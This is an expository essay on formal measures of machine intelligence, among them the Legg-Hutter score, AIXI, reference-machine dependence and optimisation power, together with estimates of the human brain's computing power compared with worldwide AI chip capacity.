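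An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. The environment is everything the agent deals with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces a verbal explanation of the goal, as treats do when people train a dog.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess.

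Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does in an environment by the total reward it can expect there, which they call its value. Without further restrictions, comparing totals would require a time limit, and the choice of limit could change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, earns 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. To avoid choosing a time limit, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1 (the coin game's rewards would have to shrink over time). The rules of each environment then determine how much late success is worth.

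The score covers every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula

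2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K, because no program much shorter than the list will produce them. An environment with complexity K has the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is also the chance of writing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit.

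The score of an agent π adds up its value V in every environment μ, multiplied by the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

This is roughly the reward an agent can expect in an environment picked at random, where simpler environments are more likely to be picked. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that, for many measures of this kind, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected reward equals its score on the measure.

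The score favours agents that do well in many environments. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that records which actions have led to reward would outscore the chess computer Deep Blue, which can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. If the shortest program for a chess environment were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and playing chess perfectly would add practically nothing to the score. Complex environments matter collectively because there are so many, but an agent has to cope with a great many of them to raise its score much.

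Legg and Hutter don't say what score a human would get on their measure. People should do well in extremely simple environments. But because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

### AIXI and the continuum

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score in 2000. He called it AIXI, and it works as follows:

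1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
3. It considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and works out how much reward each would bring under each hypothesis.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward and returns to step 2.

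AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward. It has the highest average score across environments, but other agents do better in some of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player would be saying yes every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Intelligence in their sense means choosing what is most likely to work given the evidence, even though that choice sometimes turns out badly.

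Because no agent can score higher than AIXI, Genewein and colleagues put it at the end of the continuum that includes AGI and ASI. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and some are guaranteed to get closer with more computing power. Nothing in the theory suggests that progress must stop near the human level, but the simplest approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

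Genewein and colleagues also link AIXI to current AI. A language model learns to predict text by finding compact patterns in it, which is roughly what AIXI's preference for short programs achieves in theory. They think this gives some support to the idea that today's methods could lead to ASI, but call the argument incomplete. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no knowledge, so it would probably lose its first games of chess to a specialised engine. A fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data.

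The continuum has a fixed upper end. Every score is between 0 and 1, and even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Suppose that people scored 0.6 and AIXI 0.7 (nobody knows the real figures). Every superintelligence would then score between 0.6 and 0.7. A computer the size of a solar system might score only 0.02 higher than a slightly superhuman machine, and we could infer very little from that difference alone about how much more it could do.

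### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest chess program might be only a few bits long. Theorists call the imaginary computer that runs the programs the reference machine. Changing it can reverse a ranking, even one based on only three environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
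|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.256

B: 0.4/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.241

A is slightly ahead, although B does much better in two of the three environments. Now suppose that on another reference machine the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 2:

A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.169

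B: 0.4/8 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.303

Both agents behave exactly as before, but B now leads by a wide margin.

Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. A change of 100 bits hardly matters for a billion-bit file, but K is in the exponent of the Legg-Hutter weights, so the same change can alter a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

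Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe this problem can be. For any fixed behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button, they construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one peculiar environment. As long as the agent presses left, this environment behaves as it otherwise would. If the agent ever presses anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

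An AIXI that uses this machine starts out almost certain that disobedience leads to hell. If it puts the probability at 99%, pressing another button is worth at most about 0.01 to it, so it will keep pressing left as long as it expects to earn more than that from doing so. No observation can correct this belief, because the peculiar environment and the ordinary ones look identical to an agent that always presses left. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic" prior (a prior is the set of weights an agent starts with).

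Leike and Hutter show from this that a dogmatic AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when an ordinary reference machine is used for scoring. With the rigged machine, any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds another bad prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

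A bad prior is a worse problem for an agent than for a forecaster. A forecaster sees the next item in a sequence whatever they predicted, so the evidence eventually corrects the prior. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. More exploration would help, but Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to be safe from bad priors has to take actions it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous.

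Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. The rigged machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Requiring short translation programs doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to choose a machine to translate to and from, and some rigged machines need only about 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. Rankings based on two sensible programming languages would probably agree when the agents differ greatly in intelligence, but no theorem guarantees this.

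*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. The objection is somewhat persuasive. Preferring simple explanations is a good way to learn, but that doesn't imply that success in simple worlds is worth more.

### Other objections to the score

No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate an exact Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one without any regularity, though no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence has none. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating environments at random and using a version of K that also counts a program's running time. A related test, the C-Test, asks people to complete sequences of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" has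 a complexity of 9 and continues with m. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it tests only prediction and doesn't require them to act.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the score easy to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

Another objection is that most computable environments are of no interest to anyone. Genewein and colleagues accept that the tasks could be limited to those of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, so they also suggest keeping the other tasks but giving them less weight. Either change would make the measure refer to humans again. The measure can't weight all environments equally, because "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods perform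 equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same.

The score also ignores how an agent works. Leike and Hutter prove that a large enough table of AIXI's early moves would score almost as well as AIXI, even though the table does no thinking. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that if a rat could learn as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable if the question is what a machine can do, but it means that a laptop and a planet-sized computer that behave identically get the same score.

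The deepest objection may be that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change the player. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so someone can unplug or reprogram it. AIXI can't properly consider this possibility. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it.

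The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even an almost trivial environment in which the reward always equals its last action. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. A standard correction to the probabilities fixes the problem in environments without randomness.

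In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and it predicts its own behaviour along with everyone else's. To make this consistent, the paper uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that can answer questions about machines that use the same device. The true universe can then be among the hypotheses even if it contains other agents of this kind.

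This changes what the ideal agent does. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray each other. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A classical agent treats the other player's choice as fixed and betrays, so both copies get 1. The embedded agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates and both get 3. The Legg-Hutter sum cannot include this test, because it uses the same environments for every agent, and an opponent that copies the agent being tested would be different for each one.

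Genewein and colleagues think this work addresses AIXI's exclusion from its own world and its inability to consider other agents like itself. The work doesn't make the ideal agent computable and still assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how an earlier agent of this type would treat the possibility of improving itself, a question that matters a great deal for superintelligence.

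### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures how small a target an agent can hit. You rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the share p that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power in bits is

−log₂ p

An outcome in the best half of possible outcomes scores 1 bit. One in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that qualify, so the scores of the most intelligent minds don't all fall in a narrow range below 1, as they do on the Legg-Hutter measure.

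The number of bits of optimisation depends on how you count outcomes. If a safe has 1,000 possible combinations and each one counts as an outcome, a thief needs about 10 bits to open it. If the only outcomes are "open" and "closed", the thief needs 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. With that default, the thief gets zero bits for an open safe if the owner had already left it open.

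The formula also counts luck, so someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery gets 20 bits. Averaging over many attempts would correct this. More seriously, the formula ignores effort. A thief who tries all 1,000 combinations gets the same 10 bits as one who listens to the lock and opens it on the second try. A contributor to LessWrong's *measuring optimization power* noticed a related problem with checkers. A program can now play perfectly by following fixed steps, "as deterministically as water running downhill", which suggested to the contributor that playing checkers requires no optimisation power.

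A human, a current AI and a far greater mind could all be measured on this axis for one well-defined problem, such as choosing the best battery design from an agreed list. But there is no obvious way to add the bits from battery design to those from writing a novel.

### Savings over blind search

Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin do count effort. They measure intelligence by how many orders of magnitude cheaper an agent's search is than a blind one:

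log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

If a blind search for a lock's combination takes 500 attempts on average and a skilled thief takes five, the thief scores 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to living things as simple as amoebae and flatworms, and it works just as well for software.

But scores from different problems are hard to compare. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a child who sorts a shuffled pack in 1,000 steps scores about 65 compared with shuffling at random until the cards are in order. Cutting a search through 100 yes-or-no choices from 10³⁰ steps to a million would be a far greater achievement, but it would score only 24. The child's score is higher mainly because random shuffling is such a slow way to sort cards.

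Scores on the same problem can be compared fairly, and they also show how much improvement is still possible. A superintelligence that sorted the pack in a single step would score less than 68, so it could beat the child by only three orders of magnitude.

### How efficiently a mind learns

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. Enough practice or built-in knowledge can make a system excellent at a task without making it any good at new ones. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) explains the idea as a ratio:

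speed of learning / (experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed)

If two players start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard in a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

That proviso makes people and AI hard to compare. A language model has read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, but a person starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and it is unclear how much experience that evolution should count as. Chollet proposes comparing only systems with similar starting knowledge, and benchmarking general AI against human intelligence. He also thinks that a measure of intelligence always applies to a particular range of tasks. This position is sensible, but it doesn't provide a scale that is independent of humans.

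Chollet also created ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles on which GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90%. The puzzles are meant to require little prior knowledge. The published results give the share solved and the cost per puzzle, but they don't measure the model's learning efficiency because they don't adjust for everything it learned beforehand.

The measure also works poorly for minds far more capable than ours. If a person can learn a puzzle's rule from three examples, a better learner can do it with at most three fewer. A machine that already knew every useful fact would have little left to learn, yet it could still do things nobody else could. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

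### Numbers beyond infinity

These measures all use ordinary numbers, but the logician Samuel Alexander argues in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that such numbers may be unsuitable. If you keep adding the same amount, however small, you will eventually pass any number. So if each agent in an endless series is more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, the series will eventually overtake every possible agent.

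Alexander sees no reason why intelligence has to work like this. A master agent might design better and better assistants forever while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself. The running times of computer programs follow a similar pattern. For problems of a large size n, methods that take n², n³, n⁴ and so on steps are each drastically slower than the one before, but all of them are drastically faster than a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

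You can still give such a series ordinary numbers in the right order. The assistants could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master 1. But the gaps between successive scores would shrink towards zero, even if each improvement were as big as the one before. A score with a fixed maximum might show diminishing returns for this reason alone. Alexander says only that levels of intelligence could plausibly form such a series, and nobody has shown that they do.

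*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. The first ordinal greater than every whole number is ω, followed by ω + 1 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and far beyond. Short programs can represent these ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0, a program that prints that program represents 1, and one that endlessly prints longer and longer programs of this kind represents ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a valid program. Alexander conjectures that finding each new way to reach larger ordinals requires strictly greater intelligence than finding the previous ones.

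His agents never make mistakes in mathematics. They sit in an empty room for eternity and list everything they know. No human or current AI is like that, and he notes that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals. He also concedes that intelligence probably can't be ranked on a single scale, but points out that psychologists use IQ anyway.

Alexander proves that if A knows B's program and knows that everything B believes is true, then A has a higher score than B. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a machine would presumably know the program of any machine it designed. He allows an exception for two designers who each keep half of the program secret from the other. But his measure is far from everyday intelligence because it leaves out speed, which is a large part of what people expect from a superintelligence. With unlimited time, a programmer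 could work out every move of a chess engine she had written, but she would still lose to it in a real game.

### Whether one line is enough

| Measure | Can it place a human, a current AI and a far greater mind on one axis? |
|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | yes in principle, after choosing a reference machine, but nobody can calculate the positions |
| Optimisation power | for one goal and one way of counting outcomes |
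| Savings over blind search | for one problem at a time |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | for one range of tasks, if all three start with similar knowledge |
| Alexander's ordinals | only for idealised versions that never err and never run out of time |

Every ranking of agents depends on a decision about which environments matter more. Without that decision, you could call one agent better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that by this rule no agent is better than any other, not even AIXI compared with an agent that does nothing, because for every agent some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else.

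Keith Adams (2026), who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, arguing that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that allows theorems to be proved about it. This overstates the case, since Leike and Hutter proved several theorems about the Legg-Hutter score. But their results support his suspicion that there is no single quantity for researchers to measure. He prefers to discuss the hardness of problems, which complexity theory defines precisely. Complexity theory can show that some problems are probably beyond every mind, but it doesn't rank the minds.

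Some rankings don't depend on the weights. An agent C that earned 0.95 in each of the three environments would beat both A and B on either reference machine, and with any other weights. A far greater mind might similarly outscore people in every environment they care about, and they could then rank it higher without agreeing on weights. Humans and current AI are more like A and B. On Humanity's First Exam, people did best on pictures and the models did best on logic and rules, so the weights can determine which ranks higher.

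The weights also affect C's lead over B, which is 0.145 on the first machine and 0.083 on the second.

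## The human brain on a scale of computing power

Fruit flies, mice, people and data centres can be compared on a single scale of computing power, instead of ability. The usual unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Chip makers publish this figure for their products, but a brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so researchers have to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

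### Counting signals

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. The most direct method multiplies three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second at each × FLOP needed to imitate one spike's effect

Estimates of the brain's computing power can vary a lot depending on the assumed number of synapses and how often each one signals. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and about 10 spikes a second, which gives 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. Bostrom (1998) assumed fewer synapses but 100 signals a second at each, and estimated 10¹⁷ operations per second.

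The estimate that most people now cite uses a far lower rate. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He summarised his reasoning in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Carlsmith thought an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second most plausible. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes then reach a synapse every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP for each, and he allowed up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated:

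low end: 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high end: 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would probably fit within that range too, because many of the changes involved are slow, but he was less sure of this. The brain's slower chemical signals and its cells other than neurons may well matter to how people think, but he doubted that imitating them would add much to the total.

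### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from a piece of the brain whose job he thought he understood. The retina, at the back of the eye, reports edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he noted that robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

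The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. His estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

The scaling factor is debatable. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled first scaling by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³, then switching to volume because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. Carlsmith considered factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

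The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and respond when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s when scaled up to the brain. Carlsmith gave these figures little weight because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

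Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex. An image-classifying network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s if it recognises ten pictures a second, as people can. To scale this up to a whole brain, you have to guess how much of the visual cortex classifies images and how much better it is at this than the network. Carlsmith called his guesses "very made-up", and they gave answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

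### What the brain's energy allows

Merkle's other method started from the brain's power consumption. Along an insulated nerve fibre, a spike travels in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain runs on about 25 watts, of which Merkle assumed that 10 were available for signalling:

10 / (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

He converted jumps to synapse operations by assuming that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre. A person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second. In that time, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and probably travels about 100 millimetres. This conversion is the weakest step because it follows a single path through the brain, but nerve fibres branch, and one spike can reach many synapses within a millimetre. The method also doesn't count any computing inside a cell between spikes.

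Carlsmith used a more basic limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (the Landauer limit). A 20-watt computer at that limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Several experts were confident that matching a brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than this, though the figure isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain may not work by anything like standard arithmetic.

### Simulating the brain in detail

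The highest figures are estimates of the computing power needed to copy a particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives separate estimates for different levels of detail.

| What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| electrical state of each small section of each neuron | 10²² |
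| the chemicals of metabolism as well | 10²⁵ |
| proteins as well | 10²⁶ |
| single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The last row assumes a simulation of 10²⁵ molecules, with 1,000 FLOP per molecule at each time step and 10¹⁵ time steps a second. It would be strange to call the resulting figure the brain's computing power. Simulating every molecule in a pocket calculator would also take an enormous computer, even though a very small one can do the same arithmetic.

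The second row is 1,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵, although both describe signals between neurons. Much of the gap arises because a standard simulation updates its neurons and synapses at least 1,000 times a second, even if only one spike arrives in that second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing only when an event such as a spike occurs could cut the total by a few orders of magnitude, though most simulation software doesn't yet support this.

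### One central estimate and several newer ones

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These figures estimate how much computing power is enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

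Other estimates are mostly higher. The research group AI Impacts (2015) estimated how much signalling the brain does. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of signalling to arithmetic as supercomputers, which gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's computing power at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and at 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by a second method. The first calculation assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. If they fire once a second on average, the result is about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his figure of 10¹⁵. Until neuroscientists settle which details of a neuron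 matter for thinking, new estimates will depend mostly on the assumptions behind them.

### From a fruit fly to all of humanity

A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and 5 × 10⁷ synapses, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a person. If computing needs are proportional to the number of synapses, and a person needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a mouse needs about 10¹² and a fly about 10⁸. Moravec gave a lower figure for an insect, 10⁶ instructions per second.

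For AI, the usual unit is the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for July 2026. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had the computing capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. The worldwide total would then be

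12 million / 0.27 ≈ 44 million H100s

That may be somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. At the same growth rate, the total would have reached about 30 million by the end of July.

One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which happens to be Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

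| | FLOP/s | Compared with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 10⁸ | one ten-millionth |
| Mouse | about 10¹² | one thousandth |
| One person | about 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| All AI chips, July 2026 | about 4 × 10²² (16-bit, theoretical peak) | 44 million |
| All 8.1 billion living people | about 8 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 billion |

On these figures, humanity has about 180 times as much computing power as all the AI chips. But the chips match 4.4 billion people, more than half the world's population, if a brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, and 440,000 people if it needs 10¹⁷. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, and Sharma assumes they perform only about a tenth as much computation per unit of energy as the specifications imply.

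If the stock kept tripling every year, it would overtake humanity's 8 × 10²⁴ in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI transforms the economy, because companies already spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI chips and data centres.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that people seem far apart in intelligence only because we mostly compare them with each other. Their scale runs from mice to minds far beyond ours and puts the "village idiot" and Einstein close together, as does the scale in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*. If they are right, a machine could overtake the most able person soon after reaching the level of the least able.

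This is convincing as a claim about hardware. Most healthy adult human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, while mouse and human brains differ by three orders of magnitude. If ability depended only on computing power, and a machine's computing power grew tenfold every year, the machine would cross the human range in under four months.

In practice, machines have often taken much longer. AI Impacts (2020) looked up how long programs took to get from one level of human performance to another. Chess took about 50 years and StarCraft, a strategy video game, about 20. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and AI Impacts' page on English draughts both give more than 30 years. The group also studied two image tasks, naming objects in photographs (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020) and diagnosing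 an eye disease (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*).

| Task | Start | End | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 50 years |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert | expert | about 10 years |
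| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The ImageNet results are close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect. Programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, and then only three more to match a trained one.

Years are an awkward measure of distance, because the time taken also depends on how much money and computing power researchers had. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when budgets fell about as fast as computers got cheaper, and most AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. Chess was an exception. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs went from playing very badly to beating the world champion, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold, as large as the gap between a fruit fly and a person in the table above. The programs also needed several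 good ideas.

Both can be true because AI Impacts' ranges combine talent with training, whereas the scale with Einstein on it is mainly about what different brains are capable of. A chess beginner and a grandmaster have nearly the same brain hardware, but the grandmaster has spent many years learning. For predicting how long AI will remain between an ordinary person and the best expert, the record of actual tasks seems more useful. On those tasks, the time has ranged from three years to half a century. The comparison group in a definition of superintelligence could therefore change the date AI meets it by decades in one field and hardly at all in another.

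### Memory, learning and algorithms

A computer with enough FLOP/s may still have too little memory. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take 1,250 of them, though one is enough by Carlsmith's count of operations. Measured by memory, the AI stock of July 2026 matches about 35,000 people instead of 44 million. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons is 80 times higher than Moravec's, which would reduce the number to about 440 people.

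Simulating a brain also requires moving data, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and connection speed 1.4-fold. Measuring only arithmetic can also understate progress. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

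Estimates for the brain also describe the computation needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on each picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A person's brain learns while it runs, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. The AI chips of July 2026 could together perform that many in 23 seconds at peak speed, but nobody knows how to use 10²⁴ FLOP to produce an adult's full range of abilities.

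The computing power a task needs depends heavily on the algorithm. Moravec thought Deep Blue's ability to match Kasparov in 1997 supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. By that estimate, Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of a brain's power, and Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a two-processor PC with perhaps a hundredth of Deep Blue's power. Chess had not become easier for people in those nine years, so the fraction of a brain's power a computer needed to match a champion mostly reflected how good its program was.

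Language models suggest that some kinds of thinking may be cheap. Running one takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but suppose that one uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second:

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

A machine running at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the human brain, might write better computer code than most people. This doesn't show that 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain does, since the best models still make mistakes when they count objects in a photograph.

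### How forecasts based on the brain have fared

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over his career. In the 1970s he thought 10¹² operations per second would be enough to match it, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. By 1998 his figure was 10¹⁴, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He was right, as a chip with that speed cost about $10,000 in 2020, and by 2023 gaming graphics cards for under $1,000 came close when calculating with 16-bit numbers.

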